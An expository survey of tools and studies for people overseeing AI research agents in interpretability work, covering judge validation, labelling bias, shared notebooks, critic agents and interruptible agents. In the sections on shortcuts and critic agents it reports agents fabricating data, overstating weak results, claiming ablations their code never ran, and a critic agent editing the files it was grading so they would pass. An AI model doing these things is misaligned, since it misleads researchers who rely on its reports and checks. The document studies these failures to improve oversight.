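Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* suggests starting with 50 to 100 labels and adding more if the estimate is too uncertain. That may be enough for a common behaviour. But a judge model's sensitivity to cheating can only be measured on runs that involve cheating. If cheating occurs in 1% of runs, 100 randomly chosen runs will include about one. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 10 percentage points requires about 60 runs with cheating, so a researcher sampling at random would have to label about 6,000 runs.

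Specificity is easier to measure because honest runs are plentiful, but the estimate has to be more precise. If she labels 100 honest runs and the judge model flags 5, chance could move that share by about 4 points either way. In the illustration, this uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 14%. At a true rate of 1%, the judge model would flag 5.75% of runs, compared with 5% if there were no cheating, so even a small error in the specificity estimate could hide the cheating completely.

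With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one film catalogue from only three labelled items outside it, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero.

Labelling more of the flagged runs helps, as Dubois and colleagues recommend, but it changes the calculation. Suppose the researcher labels 60 of the 120 flagged runs and 60 of the 880 cleared ones. She would typically find about 37 cheating runs in the first group and one in the second. If she pooled these labels, the sensitivity would appear to be 97% and the specificity 72%, and the corrected rate would be negative. Instead, she should scale each group up to its full size:

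$$\frac{120 \times \tfrac{37}{60} + 880 \times \tfrac{1}{60}}{1000} \approx 8.9\%.$$

This estimate is close to the true 9.3% after only 120 labels. But the single cheating run in the second group stands for almost 15 others, so finding none there would have lowered the estimate to 7.4%, and finding two would have raised it to 10.3%. The same problem affects the scores in Scout's viewer if the validation set doesn't have the same mix of runs as the full collection.

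Whichever method she uses, the researcher should report a range. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to distribute the labels that shortens it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good practical example. Its judge model decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The analysis repeated the correction 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, so the final range reflects uncertainty about both. It had to assume that the error rates applied to pairs of comments by two people, because the labelled set included no such pairs.

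### Whether the person sees the verdict first

All these calculations treat the person's labels as the truth and as independent of the judge model. An interface can undermine these assumptions by showing her the judge model's verdict before she has given her own. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 paid online workers. Their main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without AI suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

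In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, and each interview was labelled both ways.

| Study | Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
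| | GPT-4's F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| | Quotes with the theme "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Choi, Akter and colleagues | Kappa between expert and GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| | Words labelled per minute | 96 | 225 |

The same GPT-4 answers would score much higher against labels from people who saw its suggestions than against labels from people who didn't. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect. Full agreement among the five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the form already had GPT-4's answers highlighted, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are reliable if everyone saw the same suggestions.

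Suggestions can also help people notice a theme they would have overlooked, so some assisted labels may be better than the unassisted ones. Neither experiment can separate this benefit from anchoring. Even if the labels improve, they are no longer an independent test of the model that suggested them.

The size of the effect for agent transcripts is less clear. Both tasks were subjective, and online workers may be easier to influence than someone who knows the material. The study of experts found the effect on all four interviews, but the increase in kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.48, and four people are too few for a reliable average. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who were given suggestions agreed with each other more but still corrected many of the wrong suggestions. A researcher should be harder to mislead about whether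 an agent opened a certain file than about whether it was being deceptive.

One reason to show the verdict anyway is that it may save time, though the evidence is mixed. The policy experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, but Schroeder and colleagues found no time savings. With a transcript of 100,000 tokens, the judge model's citations could save the person a lot of searching.

Existing tools let people label runs with or without the judge's verdict in view. In Scout, researchers can label a run in the transcript view or next to the scan result. Meridian Labs recommends labelling next to the result because it is often more natural. This suits debugging a prompt, but Dubois and colleagues advise that people who make validation labels should ideally not know the scanner's verdict. Potato, the open-source labelling tool that Schroeder and colleagues used, has a mode for each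 purpose. Its *judge calibration* mode hides the models' answers until the person has labelled a sample, while its *judge alignment* mode can show the verdict beside the person's label.

In Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow*, a person first grades an AI assistant's answers from 1 to 5 in a view that hides the judge model's grades and reasons. She then switches to a second view to compare the grades and find out why they differ. The interface scores the match as 100% for identical grades, minus 25 points for each grade of difference. Unlike kappa, this score doesn't correct for chance. If the human grades were spread evenly, a judge model that gave every answer a 3 would score 70%, which Microsoft would rate as "fair".

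A Docent user can follow the same order if her account holds reading steps for approval. While the plan waits, she can label the runs that the query selected, then approve the reading step. When she compares her labels with the judge model's verdicts, she should keep the original labels and record any changes separately, because rereading a run they disagree on may show that she missed something in the transcript. She should also reread some of the runs on which she and the judge model agreed. If she rechecks only the disagreements, every correction to her labels will move them towards the judge model's verdicts, and the mistakes they share will stay in the data.

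## Sharing a live notebook with an agent

Docent and Scout work on records that already exist. To find out how a model computes something, an agent usually has to make its own data by loading the model, recording activations, changing some of them and running the model again. In October 2025, Goodfire released Scribe, an open-source tool that lets a coding agent do this in a live notebook while a person follows along. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports that the company's biggest lesson from several months of using agents for interpretability was that agents do experiments much better with a running notebook than with scripts.

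A notebook is a document made of cells of code or text. When someone runs a code cell, its output appears underneath. The code runs in a Python session that stays open, so whatever one cell loads is available to cells run later.

### From a tool call to a figure

Scribe connects Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI to a Jupyter server, the software that runs notebooks. Suppose a researcher wants to know which layer of a model best separates true statements from false ones. The agent loads the model in the first cell and records its activations on a few hundred statements in the second. In the third, it trains a small classifier on each layer's activations and plots the accuracy.

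The agent sends the code for each cell in a tool call and gets back the output, which may be text, an error message or a figure. It can look at a plot, notice that accuracy jumps at one layer, and write the next cell based on that. The researcher can read the same cells and outputs, and between cells can question the labels or ask for a different plot. Some agents only edit the notebook file, so the researcher has to run the code herself and report the output.

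Every run of a script starts from nothing, so if the third step contains a misspelled variable, the agent has to load the model again to test its correction. If loading takes four minutes and the agent makes five such mistakes, it spends 24 minutes loading the model, compared with 4 in a notebook.

Goodfire's agents also tended to create new files instead of editing existing ones, which left near-duplicate scripts with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py" and many loose images. A reviewer then has to work out which script produced which figure. Scribe keeps the code, results and comments for one experiment together in a notebook, and Goodfire has its agent name each notebook with the time and a short description.

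However, a notebook can hide changes that a script can't. If the agent switches off a group of neurons in one cell, then rewrites that cell without switching them back on, every later measurement describes the altered model, but the notebook no longer shows the code that altered it. Restarting the session and running all the cells in order would expose the problem, but somebody has to think of doing so.

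A notebook session also needs its own sandbox, because code that runs there can get around the coding agent's usual permission checks.

### Goodfire's demonstrations

In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe some example code, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It asked the agent to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biological concepts. One feature the agent returned, number 2812, is active on the regions that code for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to build proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature and included it in their paper on Evo 2.

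The match is encouraging because the request was so vague and people had found the same feature independently. But it is one success, and Goodfire doesn't report whether the agent's other features were valid. The language model may also have learned in training that ribosomal RNA was a good thing to look for.

In another demonstration, the agent steered Flux, an image generator, by taking the difference between the activations for smiling and frowning faces and adding it to new images. The agent also looked for the neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi, and found a direction in a vision model's weights that could be removed to reduce unwanted memorisation.

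These are Goodfire's own examples, and the company didn't give the same tasks to an agent that had only scripts. They are evidence that an agent can run useful experiments in a notebook, but the notebook may not be the reason it succeeded.

### How much the open session helps

A controlled comparison exists, but for another kind of work. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *I-PTC*, tested agents on 240 simulated office and household tasks, such as finding a time when four people can meet. The agents wrote code in either a persistent session or one that started afresh each time. With everything else equal, the results were:

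| | Fresh start each time | Persistent session |
|---|---|---|
| Success, GPT-5.4 mini | 59.1% | 61.3% |
| Success, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Tokens per task, GPT-5.4 mini | 72,000 | 129,000 |
| Tokens per task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 122,000 | 130,000 |

Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two additions to the system, separately and together. The persistent session did better in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but it would be surprising for all eight to be positive by chance.

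The complete system used far fewer tokens than the ordinary one, mostly because one of its additions let agents look up a tool's description only when they needed it. Two Claude models did slightly worse with the complete system. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 83.9% to 80.6%.

The difference was larger for follow-up questions. When a user asked for a variation on the first answer, agents that started afresh needed about 27 to 31 calls to the simulated services, while those with the complete system needed 4 to 8 because they could reuse the data they already had. This part of the test is the closest to what happens when a researcher looks at a plot and asks for another one.

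In these tasks, a typical cell ran in less than a hundredth of a second and there was no large model to load, so restarting took little time. The benefit is probably greater in interpretability.

Some interpretability projects work without an open session. The agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) run each piece of code in a new process, with the model and some helper functions already set up. They have to repeat any other preparation, but forgotten changes can't carry over from earlier experiments.

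Scripts can be enough when the goal is a clear number. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve sparse autoencoders on a synthetic benchmark whose true features are known. Working from a written task file, Claude repeatedly chose an idea, ran the experiment and wrote a report. It raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions. Part of the gain came from adapting a 2010 algorithm that the researcher had never heard of. It is still unclear whether these improvements carry over to sparse autoencoders for real language models.

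### Shortcuts, positive spin and imaginary breakthroughs

Most interpretability questions have no score or test that settles them, so an agent has to judge when an experiment is finished and whether to believe the result. Goodfire found that agents are biased towards optimism in these judgements, and describes three ways this happens.

When an agent couldn't download a dataset, it made up data and plotted the trend it expected to find. It explained this in its reasoning, but someone who looked only at the figure would see a normal result.

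Agents may put a positive spin on weak results. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", but whether that is true depends on how common the property being detected is. If half the examples have it, a coin toss gets an F1 of 0.5 and answering "yes" every time gets 0.67. If only one in a hundred has it, 0.5 is far better than chance. Agents may also build their final report around the one input out of 100 on which a method worked.

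An agent may make a mistake that gives a classifier 100% accuracy and treat the result as a breakthrough. An experienced researcher would immediately suspect a bug, such as the answers leaking into the classifier's input.

There is independent evidence of the same problems. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 20 interpretability studies by an agent built on Scribe, along with 10 code repositories by people. In one study, the agent tried to find the circuit (the set of components responsible for a behaviour) that a model uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. A common measure is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. If the circuit is a good explanation, it should keep most of this difference when it works alone:

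$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{difference with the circuit alone}}{\text{difference with the full model}} \times 100\%.$$

The result was −4.2%, which means the circuit slightly favored the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. The task comes from a well-known paper, so Bai and colleagues suspect the agent remembered the published conclusion.

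In another study, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was higher, at 0.72, so the agent apparently wasn't trying to make its circuit look better, but readers couldn't tell how little data it had used. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, describes agents that claimed to have switched off components to test their importance when their code didn't do so.

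Claude can also wrongly reject an idea. In one round of the sparse-autoencoder project, a bug kept Claude's experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently declared that the idea didn't work. It found the bug after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running. A false negative like this is probably harder to notice than an implausibly good result, because people rarely check why an unpromising idea failed.

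### Critic agents

Goodfire's remedy is to have a second agent, called a *critic agent*, look for such mistakes. It describes three versions. One reviews the experiment after it ends. Another watches during the session and steps in when it spots a shortcut. In the third, the researcher discusses the ongoing session with a different language model. In one example, GPT-5 read the record of a Claude Sonnet 4 session and found an error in the code. Goodfire doesn't report how often critics catch errors or raise false alarms.

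Bai and colleagues measured this for a critic that works after the experiment. Their MechEvalAgent, which also uses Claude Code and Scribe, answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each study. It runs the original code, then tries to reproduce the results without access to the report so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results. The critic also tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

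People completed the same checklists independently, and the critic agreed with them on more than 80% of the answers. It caught 67 of the 87 problems people found and flagged 51 others. If all 138 problems are real, the critic found 86% of them and the people found 63%. The people averaged 2.2 hours per study, while the critic usually needed less than 30 minutes for the agent's studies and about an hour for the human ones.

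The comparison favours the critic somewhat. Bai and colleagues ran the critic three times and counted every problem found in any run, which catches more real problems but also more false alarms. Many of the disagreements were about repeated code, which is untidy but doesn't make a conclusion wrong. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each study. They later gave the critic's assessments more than 4.7 out of 5, but only after reading its explanations, which could have influenced them.

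The critic was much less reliable when it could not run the code. Agreement with people fell to about 45% on average for versions that could only read the report or the code, and these versions also failed too many studies. A critic that only reads a finished notebook may therefore fall well short of the headline figures.

Critics can also be too optimistic. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes changed the files it was assessing so that they would pass, although it had been told not to. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files. MechEvalAgent also missed some misleading claims that people caught. For example, an agent reported an effect of +0.13 for a neuron as the average over several language tasks, when it came from translation alone.

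Using a different model as the critic, as Goodfire did with GPT-5, should help when the first model has a systematic blind spot. Bai and colleagues used Claude Code throughout and left combinations of models to future work. They measured only whether the critic finds problems, not whether an agent that receives its criticism reaches better conclusions.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

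Some mistakes happen because the agent doesn't know what the rest of the team knows. For many programming tasks, the current code contains most of what an agent needs. Research also depends on things like a Slack thread about last month's results, ideas someone tried and abandoned, and hunches colleagues have developed over weeks of conversation.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find features for sarcasm. She learned over lunch that a colleague's sarcasm dataset is useless because all the sarcastic examples end in exclamation marks. The agent doesn't know this, so when it finds the dataset, it trains a classifier on it and reports excellent accuracy. She could have warned it in one sentence, but she had no reason to think of the dataset until she saw the result.

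This makes the knowledge hard to hand over, even to an agent that could read every message. Much of it was never in a message, and the researcher often can't tell which parts matter until the agent makes a mistake. She also can't easily write down when to follow a surprising result and when to give up. Goodfire doubts that even the best instruction file can replace the understanding a colleague builds up during a project.

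Facts about tools are easier to pass on. *Automating AI Safety* proposes that agents write a guide to a software package from their own experience, and that a new agent then attempt a task given only the task and the guide. If it gets stuck, the guide is missing something. Mao and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding short notes about past errors to the tool descriptions. Agents made 82 tool errors in 100 tasks when the notes were updated after every task, and 181 when they weren't updated during the run. But the success rate didn't improve (80.6% with the updates and 81.8% without), and a wrong note could mislead every later agent.

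A record of past experiments can also limit what an agent tries. In the sparse-autoencoder project, Claude could read its previous reports, so it kept building on the first ideas that had worked, and the researcher had to push it to try something different. The researcher could have hidden the old reports, but Claude might then have repeated failed experiments.

Goodfire's alternative is to give several agents the same open question. They typically try different approaches, and Goodfire counts it as a replication if they reach the same conclusion. But agents that use the same language model and the same flawed dataset can all make the same mistake.

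### From notebooks to hosted workbenches

By 2026, setting up such a session had become much easier. Seer, an open-source library that builds on Scribe, lets a researcher define an experiment's model, files and software in code. It then starts a sandbox on a rented GPU, where the agent works in a notebook that the researcher can open and watch. Experiments typically take 10 minutes to an hour, and the GPU costs about $1 to $2 per hour. Because the setup is in code, the researcher can repeat an investigation or run several versions at once. Seer's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund lists as a risk that researchers will keep using Claude Code with their own notebooks, which suggests that this simpler arrangement already works for many of them.

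Goodfire turned its internal tools into Silico, a hosted workbench that costs $1,000 a month. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer and a co-author of its post on Scribe, says this price covers about 5 to 10 autonomous experiments a week. Agents can work on a question for a day or two, on models with more than a trillion parameters. Balsam compares the user to a professor with a hundred graduate students. The user receives finished results and can open the code behind any of them, so she no longer has to follow the work cell by cell.

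Reloading models and sorting through stray files should therefore take up much less of a researcher's time than they did in 2025. It is harder to say whether the agents' judgement has improved as much. Silico uses groups of agents to make up for some of their individual weaknesses. But Balsam says that even a brilliant agent can miss a detail that invalidates its result, and that people still have to know when to push back. He reports that users find Silico's choice of experiments much better than that of other tools, and he hopes to find ways to measure this. Until someone measures it, the best evidence on reliability still comes from studies of older agents, such as the one by Bai and colleagues.

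Silico partly addresses the problem of unwritten knowledge. Goodfire's researchers wrote its skills and prompts by hand, so the agents start with advice on how to choose and run experiments. Users can also share a project, which someone else can copy and continue in a different direction. But general advice wouldn't have warned the agent about the exclamation marks, and a shared project contains only what its owner put there. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent that "learns over time", but doesn't explain what the agent remembers or how a researcher can correct it.

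## Interrupting and correcting an agent while it works

A researcher who waits for an agent's finished result may find that it spent a day on the wrong dataset. If she notices the problem earlier, she can step in and save much of that time. In a shared notebook, she can step in between cells. Other designs let her pause an agent partway through a task, question it, or change its plan and files herself. Most of the evidence on whether stepping in helps comes from agents that search the web and write reports, not from interpretability work.

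### Understanding a model by talking to it

In the most ambitious proposal for dialogue, the researcher talks to the model she is studying. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines *agentic interpretability* as a conversation in which a language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. To do this well, the model has to keep track of what she knows and where she is confused. Kim and colleagues call the usual approach of opening up a model and examining its parts *inspective*. Feature pages and attribution graphs are inspective tools.

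Suppose a researcher wants to know which answers a model rates highly. The model might tell her that it gives flowery answers high ratings, detect that she takes "flowery" to mean "long", and show her a short, flowery answer that it rates highly. It could then test her on new examples.

Kim and colleagues also propose such a quiz as one of their tests. If a person correctly predicts the model's verdict on 60 of 100 new answers before the conversation and on 85 afterwards, she has learned something about the model. When the goal is to improve the model, they suggest checking whether the new version's answers score higher on average than the old version's answers to the same questions. This is weaker evidence of understanding, because ordinary training could produce the same improvement.

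The main drawback of Kim and colleagues' conversational approach is that it can miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive, because a conversation covers only what the person asks about and what the model brings up. They consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes work, such as looking for hidden goals. Even a cooperative model may not know why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who forms correct sentences but can't explain the grammar.

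Kim and colleagues also imagine combining both approaches in "open-model surgery", in which researchers change a model's internals while talking to it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A researcher could suppress the features for Texas and ask the model to explain how its answers had changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence that she controls. But if the explanation didn't fit, she still wouldn't know whether the model was lying or just had poor insight into itself. Kim and colleagues report no experiments with this method.

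Any such method would be hard to evaluate because each explanation in a conversation depends on the user's earlier replies, whereas two researchers who compute an attribution graph with the same settings get the same graph. Kim and colleagues call this *human-entangled-in-the-loop*, because the person's replies are part of the method. This makes studies difficult to repeat, and a better result may come from a more capable user rather than a better method. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for the user during development, and testing with real people for practical results, such as whether they debug a model faster. Stand-ins are inexpensive, but a language model may easily follow an explanation that would confuse a person.

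A conversation also leaves nothing for colleagues to inspect. Kim et al. propose that the model write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, which people can then correct. The summary would need checking too, since the model under study would write it.

### From a doctor's correction to a permanent edit

In January 2026, Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, set out a research agenda at the University of Oxford in which the person corrects the model itself. She is an expert in her own field and needs no knowledge of neural networks. In the main example, a family doctor asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery, then asks which factors it considered. The proposed system would handle her correction as follows:

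1. An investigator model reads the medical model's activations, as an activation oracle does, and answers that age and heart condition mattered most, but that hair colour also played a part.
2. The doctor replies that hair colour should not matter.
3. An agent finds the components that carry this information and tries several edits on held-out cases. It measures how often each edit fixes the problem and how much it harms other abilities.
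4. The agent presents its preferred edit with the predicted side effects, and the doctor approves or rejects it.
5. The agent changes the model's weights permanently and tests the result.

The doctor's words may be too vague for the third step. If she says the model gives too much weight to age, the agent can't tell how much weight would be right, and removing age altogether would be dangerous. Barez wants the agent to ask her in such cases.

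One way to make the edit is to train the medical model until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour is influencing the decision. The check in Barez's example is to ask the investigator the same question on test cases. A "No" is weak evidence that the edit worked, because the edit was designed to produce that answer, and the model might still use hair colour in a form the investigator can't detect. Barez's wider set of checks includes better tests, such as looking for substitutes. For instance, a model that no longer relies on age might have started to rely on date of birth. For hair colour, the agent could change only that detail in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation stays the same.

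A permanent edit would let one doctor's correction improve the model for later patients, but a bad correction would affect them too. One of Barez's own examples illustrates the risk. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system reports that the model has neglected jet lag, which an edit could correct. But jet lag causes neither symptom, and breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. An edit that made the model favour jet lag could lead it to miss a clot in a later patient, who could die.

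Barez describes a proposal, not a working system, and acknowledges that experts may disagree and that two corrections, each harmless on its own, could together cause a new problem.

### Pausing a research agent and editing its files

*Deep research agents* search the web, often for 5 to 30 minutes, and write a report. Most give the user little or no control once the search has started.

ResearStudio (Yang and Weng, 2025) is an open-source exception that gives a person and an agent a shared workspace. One language model, the planner, writes a to-do list in an ordinary text file, and another, the executor, carries out the steps. A web page shows each action and file as it appears. The user can pause the run, which blocks all further calls to the language models. She can then rewrite the to-do list, correct a script or run her own commands before she lets the agent continue. When she changes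 a file, the system notifies the executor. A viewer records successive versions of each file, so she can go back to an earlier one or branch from it.

Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and several tools. It answered 69.7% correctly according to their table, or 70.9% according to their text, compared with 67.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Nobody intervened during these runs. The result suggests that an agent can perform well in a system built for interruption, but Yang and Weng acknowledge that they haven't yet measured whether interruption helps.

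Yang and Weng report that a typical run takes about 25 steps in 20 minutes, or one step every 48 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step 5 and the user notices at step 10, it has wasted about 4 minutes. If she notices only at the end, it has wasted 16. To save those 12 minutes, she has to watch closely enough to spot the mistake, and her time is usually worth more than the agent's. Catching a mistake early could save much more time in an interpretability experiment that runs all day, but nobody can watch that closely for that long. Yang and Weng plan to add automatic alerts for possible errors.

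### What the 63% improvement compares

Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, measured the effect of intervention. Their research agent, Deep Cognition, displays its reasoning and search terms, asks multiple-choice questions when a request is vague, and has a pause button. They say interaction improved its reports by 63% on average.

Thirteen graduate students each brought an open-ended question that they wanted answered and worked on it with Deep Cognition for up to 30 minutes. They put the same question to three commercial systems and rated the reports from 1 to 5 for organisation, use of recent research, coverage, depth, relevance and helpfulness. Averaging the six ratings gives:

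| Source of the report | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Deep Cognition without interaction | 2.52 |
| Grok 3 | 3.15 |
| OpenAI | 3.75 |
| Deep Cognition with interaction | 4.10 |
| Gemini | 4.30 |

The 63% is the increase from 2.52 to 4.10, so it compares Deep Cognition with itself. In their conclusion, Ye and colleagues call it an improvement "over non-interactive systems", which is misleading, because Gemini's reports scored slightly higher than Deep Cognition's without anyone stepping in. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the ratings had run from 0 to 4, the same 1.6-point increase would have been 104%.

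The instructions probably raised the ratings as well. Ye and colleagues told participants to aim for 4 or 5 on every measure before they stopped, and the participants then rated reports they had helped shape. Despite these limits, the comparison suggests that half an hour of a person's guidance can bring a weak research agent up to roughly the level of a strong one. We can't tell from it whether the same guidance would have improved Gemini.

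Participants also rated the experience of working with each system, and Deep Cognition did much better. It scored 4.73 for fine-grained interaction, compared with 3.27 for Gemini, and 4.52 for whether the results were worth the effort, compared with 4.08. These ratings are good evidence that people like being able to step in, though a system built around interruption is likely to do well on such questions.

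A second test had right and wrong answers. Ye and colleagues chose 22 questions from a Chinese benchmark of difficult web searches:

| Who worked on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Deep Cognition with four people at graduate level | 16 |
| Deep Cognition with four people at middle-school level | 10 |
| Deep Cognition alone | 9 |
| Gemini | 9 |
| OpenAI | 9 |
| Grok 3 | 5 |

Letting people interrupt the agent added one correct answer when they knew little and seven when they knew more, so the benefit seems to come from the person's knowledge. But the graduates might have found some of the answers without Deep Cognition, and no group used an ordinary search engine to test this. With 22 questions and four people in each group, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

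Participants stepped in when they could clarify the question or supply sources they already knew, and when they saw a web page that deserved a closer look. They mostly left the agent alone while it reasoned and summarised. This may be the most useful finding for interface designers. Eight of the thirteen participants mentioned that the agent had brought up aspects they hadn't thought of. One started with trends in interfaces for interpretable machine learning and ended by asking which fields the researchers in that area had moved to, which a plan approved for her original question would have missed.

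Leaving summaries to the agent is riskier, because later steps can miss whatever a summary omits, as in Docent's Analysis Plans. People prefer not to check these summaries, but a mistake in one may do a lot of damage.

### Recording what the person changed

If a person can step in at any time, the final result depends on her actions as well as the agent's. A chat log preserves her words but often not what they referred to. For example, a colleague who reads "Leave out the last three" can't tell which three she meant without seeing the list that was on the screen.

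In October 2026, Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, proposed a standard format for recording such exchanges. They treat each one as a change from one state of the work to the next:

$$I_i: S_i \xrightarrow{(R_i,\, A_i,\, F_i)} S_{i+1}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the state before the exchange, $R_i$ the person's request, $A_i$ the AI's response and $F_i$ the person's assessment of it. If a student's code fails and she asks for help, $S_i$ includes the code and the error message, and $S_{i+1}$ includes her next version. The record also includes the full prompt, the task and the details of the model that answered. Inferences from the record, such as that the student was recovering from an error, stay separate from what the system observed.

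Taufer and colleagues built this into JupyterLab, a popular notebook program, and recorded about 800 exchanges in a university course with 35 students and four assignments. The surrounding state matters because two students can have nearly identical chat logs, each asking for help a dozen times, while their notebooks show that one is fixing her own code and the other is pasting in answers.

The same record could help a researcher tell whether a finding came from her agent or from a hint she gave it. It would need to cover more than the classroom version, which saved the code and output of the active cell and so could miss changes earlier cells had left in memory.

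In *Working Through Representation*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) propose a *malleable workspace* as an alternative to chat. It is a visual arrangement of notes, sources and questions that both the person and the agent can reorganise. The agent can read the arrangement when the person asks for something, so she doesn't have to explain it in the prompt. The researchers compared 58 papers and found that systems more often let an agent add or revise individual items than reorganise existing ones.

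Chen and colleagues built such a workspace, MalleableSpace. Seven experienced users of AI agents worked with it for three months. One collected findings from interviews and asked an agent to group them by theme. She found the categories too loose, so she and the agent merged them into three broader themes, and her comments on unresolved points stayed on the canvas. An interpretability researcher could sort features into supernodes in much the same way.

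The study began with a built-in agent, but participants had to copy context by hand into their other tools. So in the fourth week, Chen and colleagues let them connect their own agents, and later gave those agents more power to change the workspace. Transluce did something similar with Docent. The study gives good examples of how people use a shared workspace, but it had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the workspace improved their work.

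### Approving, asking and editing directly

Suppose an agent has prepared a sarcasm dataset with the same flaw as the colleague's: all the sarcastic examples end in an exclamation mark, but only some of the sincere ones do. The researcher notices this after the agent has trained a classifier and just before it runs a steering test. Her options depend on how much control she has.

If she can only approve or reject, she can stop the steering test but can't repair the dataset. Docent's read-only plan view gives her about this much control in the browser. Provenance stays simple because the agent wrote every step, and the record needs only her decision and the version she saw. Nothing becomes outdated, since no later work exists. But the agent can't tell from a bare rejection what was wrong, and it may propose a different steering test on the same flawed data.

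If she can ask the agent for a revision, she might type "get rid of the exclamation marks". Participants in the Deep Cognition study had this kind of control, because Ye and colleagues barred them from editing the report by hand. The agent may misunderstand and remove the marks only from the sarcastic sentences. An exclamation mark then becomes a reliable sign of sincerity, and the classifier can still rely on punctuation to tell the two apart. The record should therefore include her request, the state it referred to and the change the agent made. The agent also has to repeat everything that used the old dataset. In Docent, rerunning the script repeats the affected steps automatically. In a notebook, the agent has to remember which cells to run again, and may keep using the old classifier because it is still in memory.

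If she can edit the dataset directly, she can remove the marks in seconds, and the agent can't misinterpret her. But if she doesn't also change the old instructions in the script that produced the dataset, the marks will return the next time the agent runs it. The record must also show that she made the change, or a colleague will attribute it to the agent. ResearStudio's file history and its notice to the executor help with this, but Yang and Weng don't describe a way to mark the old activations and classifier as outdated.

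| Control | Provenance | Work that used the changed step |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only | Simple: the agent's step and the person's decision | None exists yet, but mistakes in earlier steps remain |
| Ask the agent to revise | Needs the request, the state it referred to and the resulting change | The agent must repeat it, unless the system does so automatically |
| Edit directly | Needs a version history that shows who made each change | Easily becomes outdated without anyone noticing |

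A sensible system would let the researcher edit the script that makes the dataset and would then rerun every later step. MalleableSpace lets users edit items directly and review an agent's changes, which they can keep or undo. Undoing a change works well as long as nobody has built on it.

The permanent edits in Barez's agenda are the hardest to undo. If a hospital discovers that the first of ten corrections was wrong, it can restore the weights from before that correction, but this also removes the other nine. The agent chose and tested those nine on a model that already included the mistake, so somebody would have to retest each one before reapplying it.
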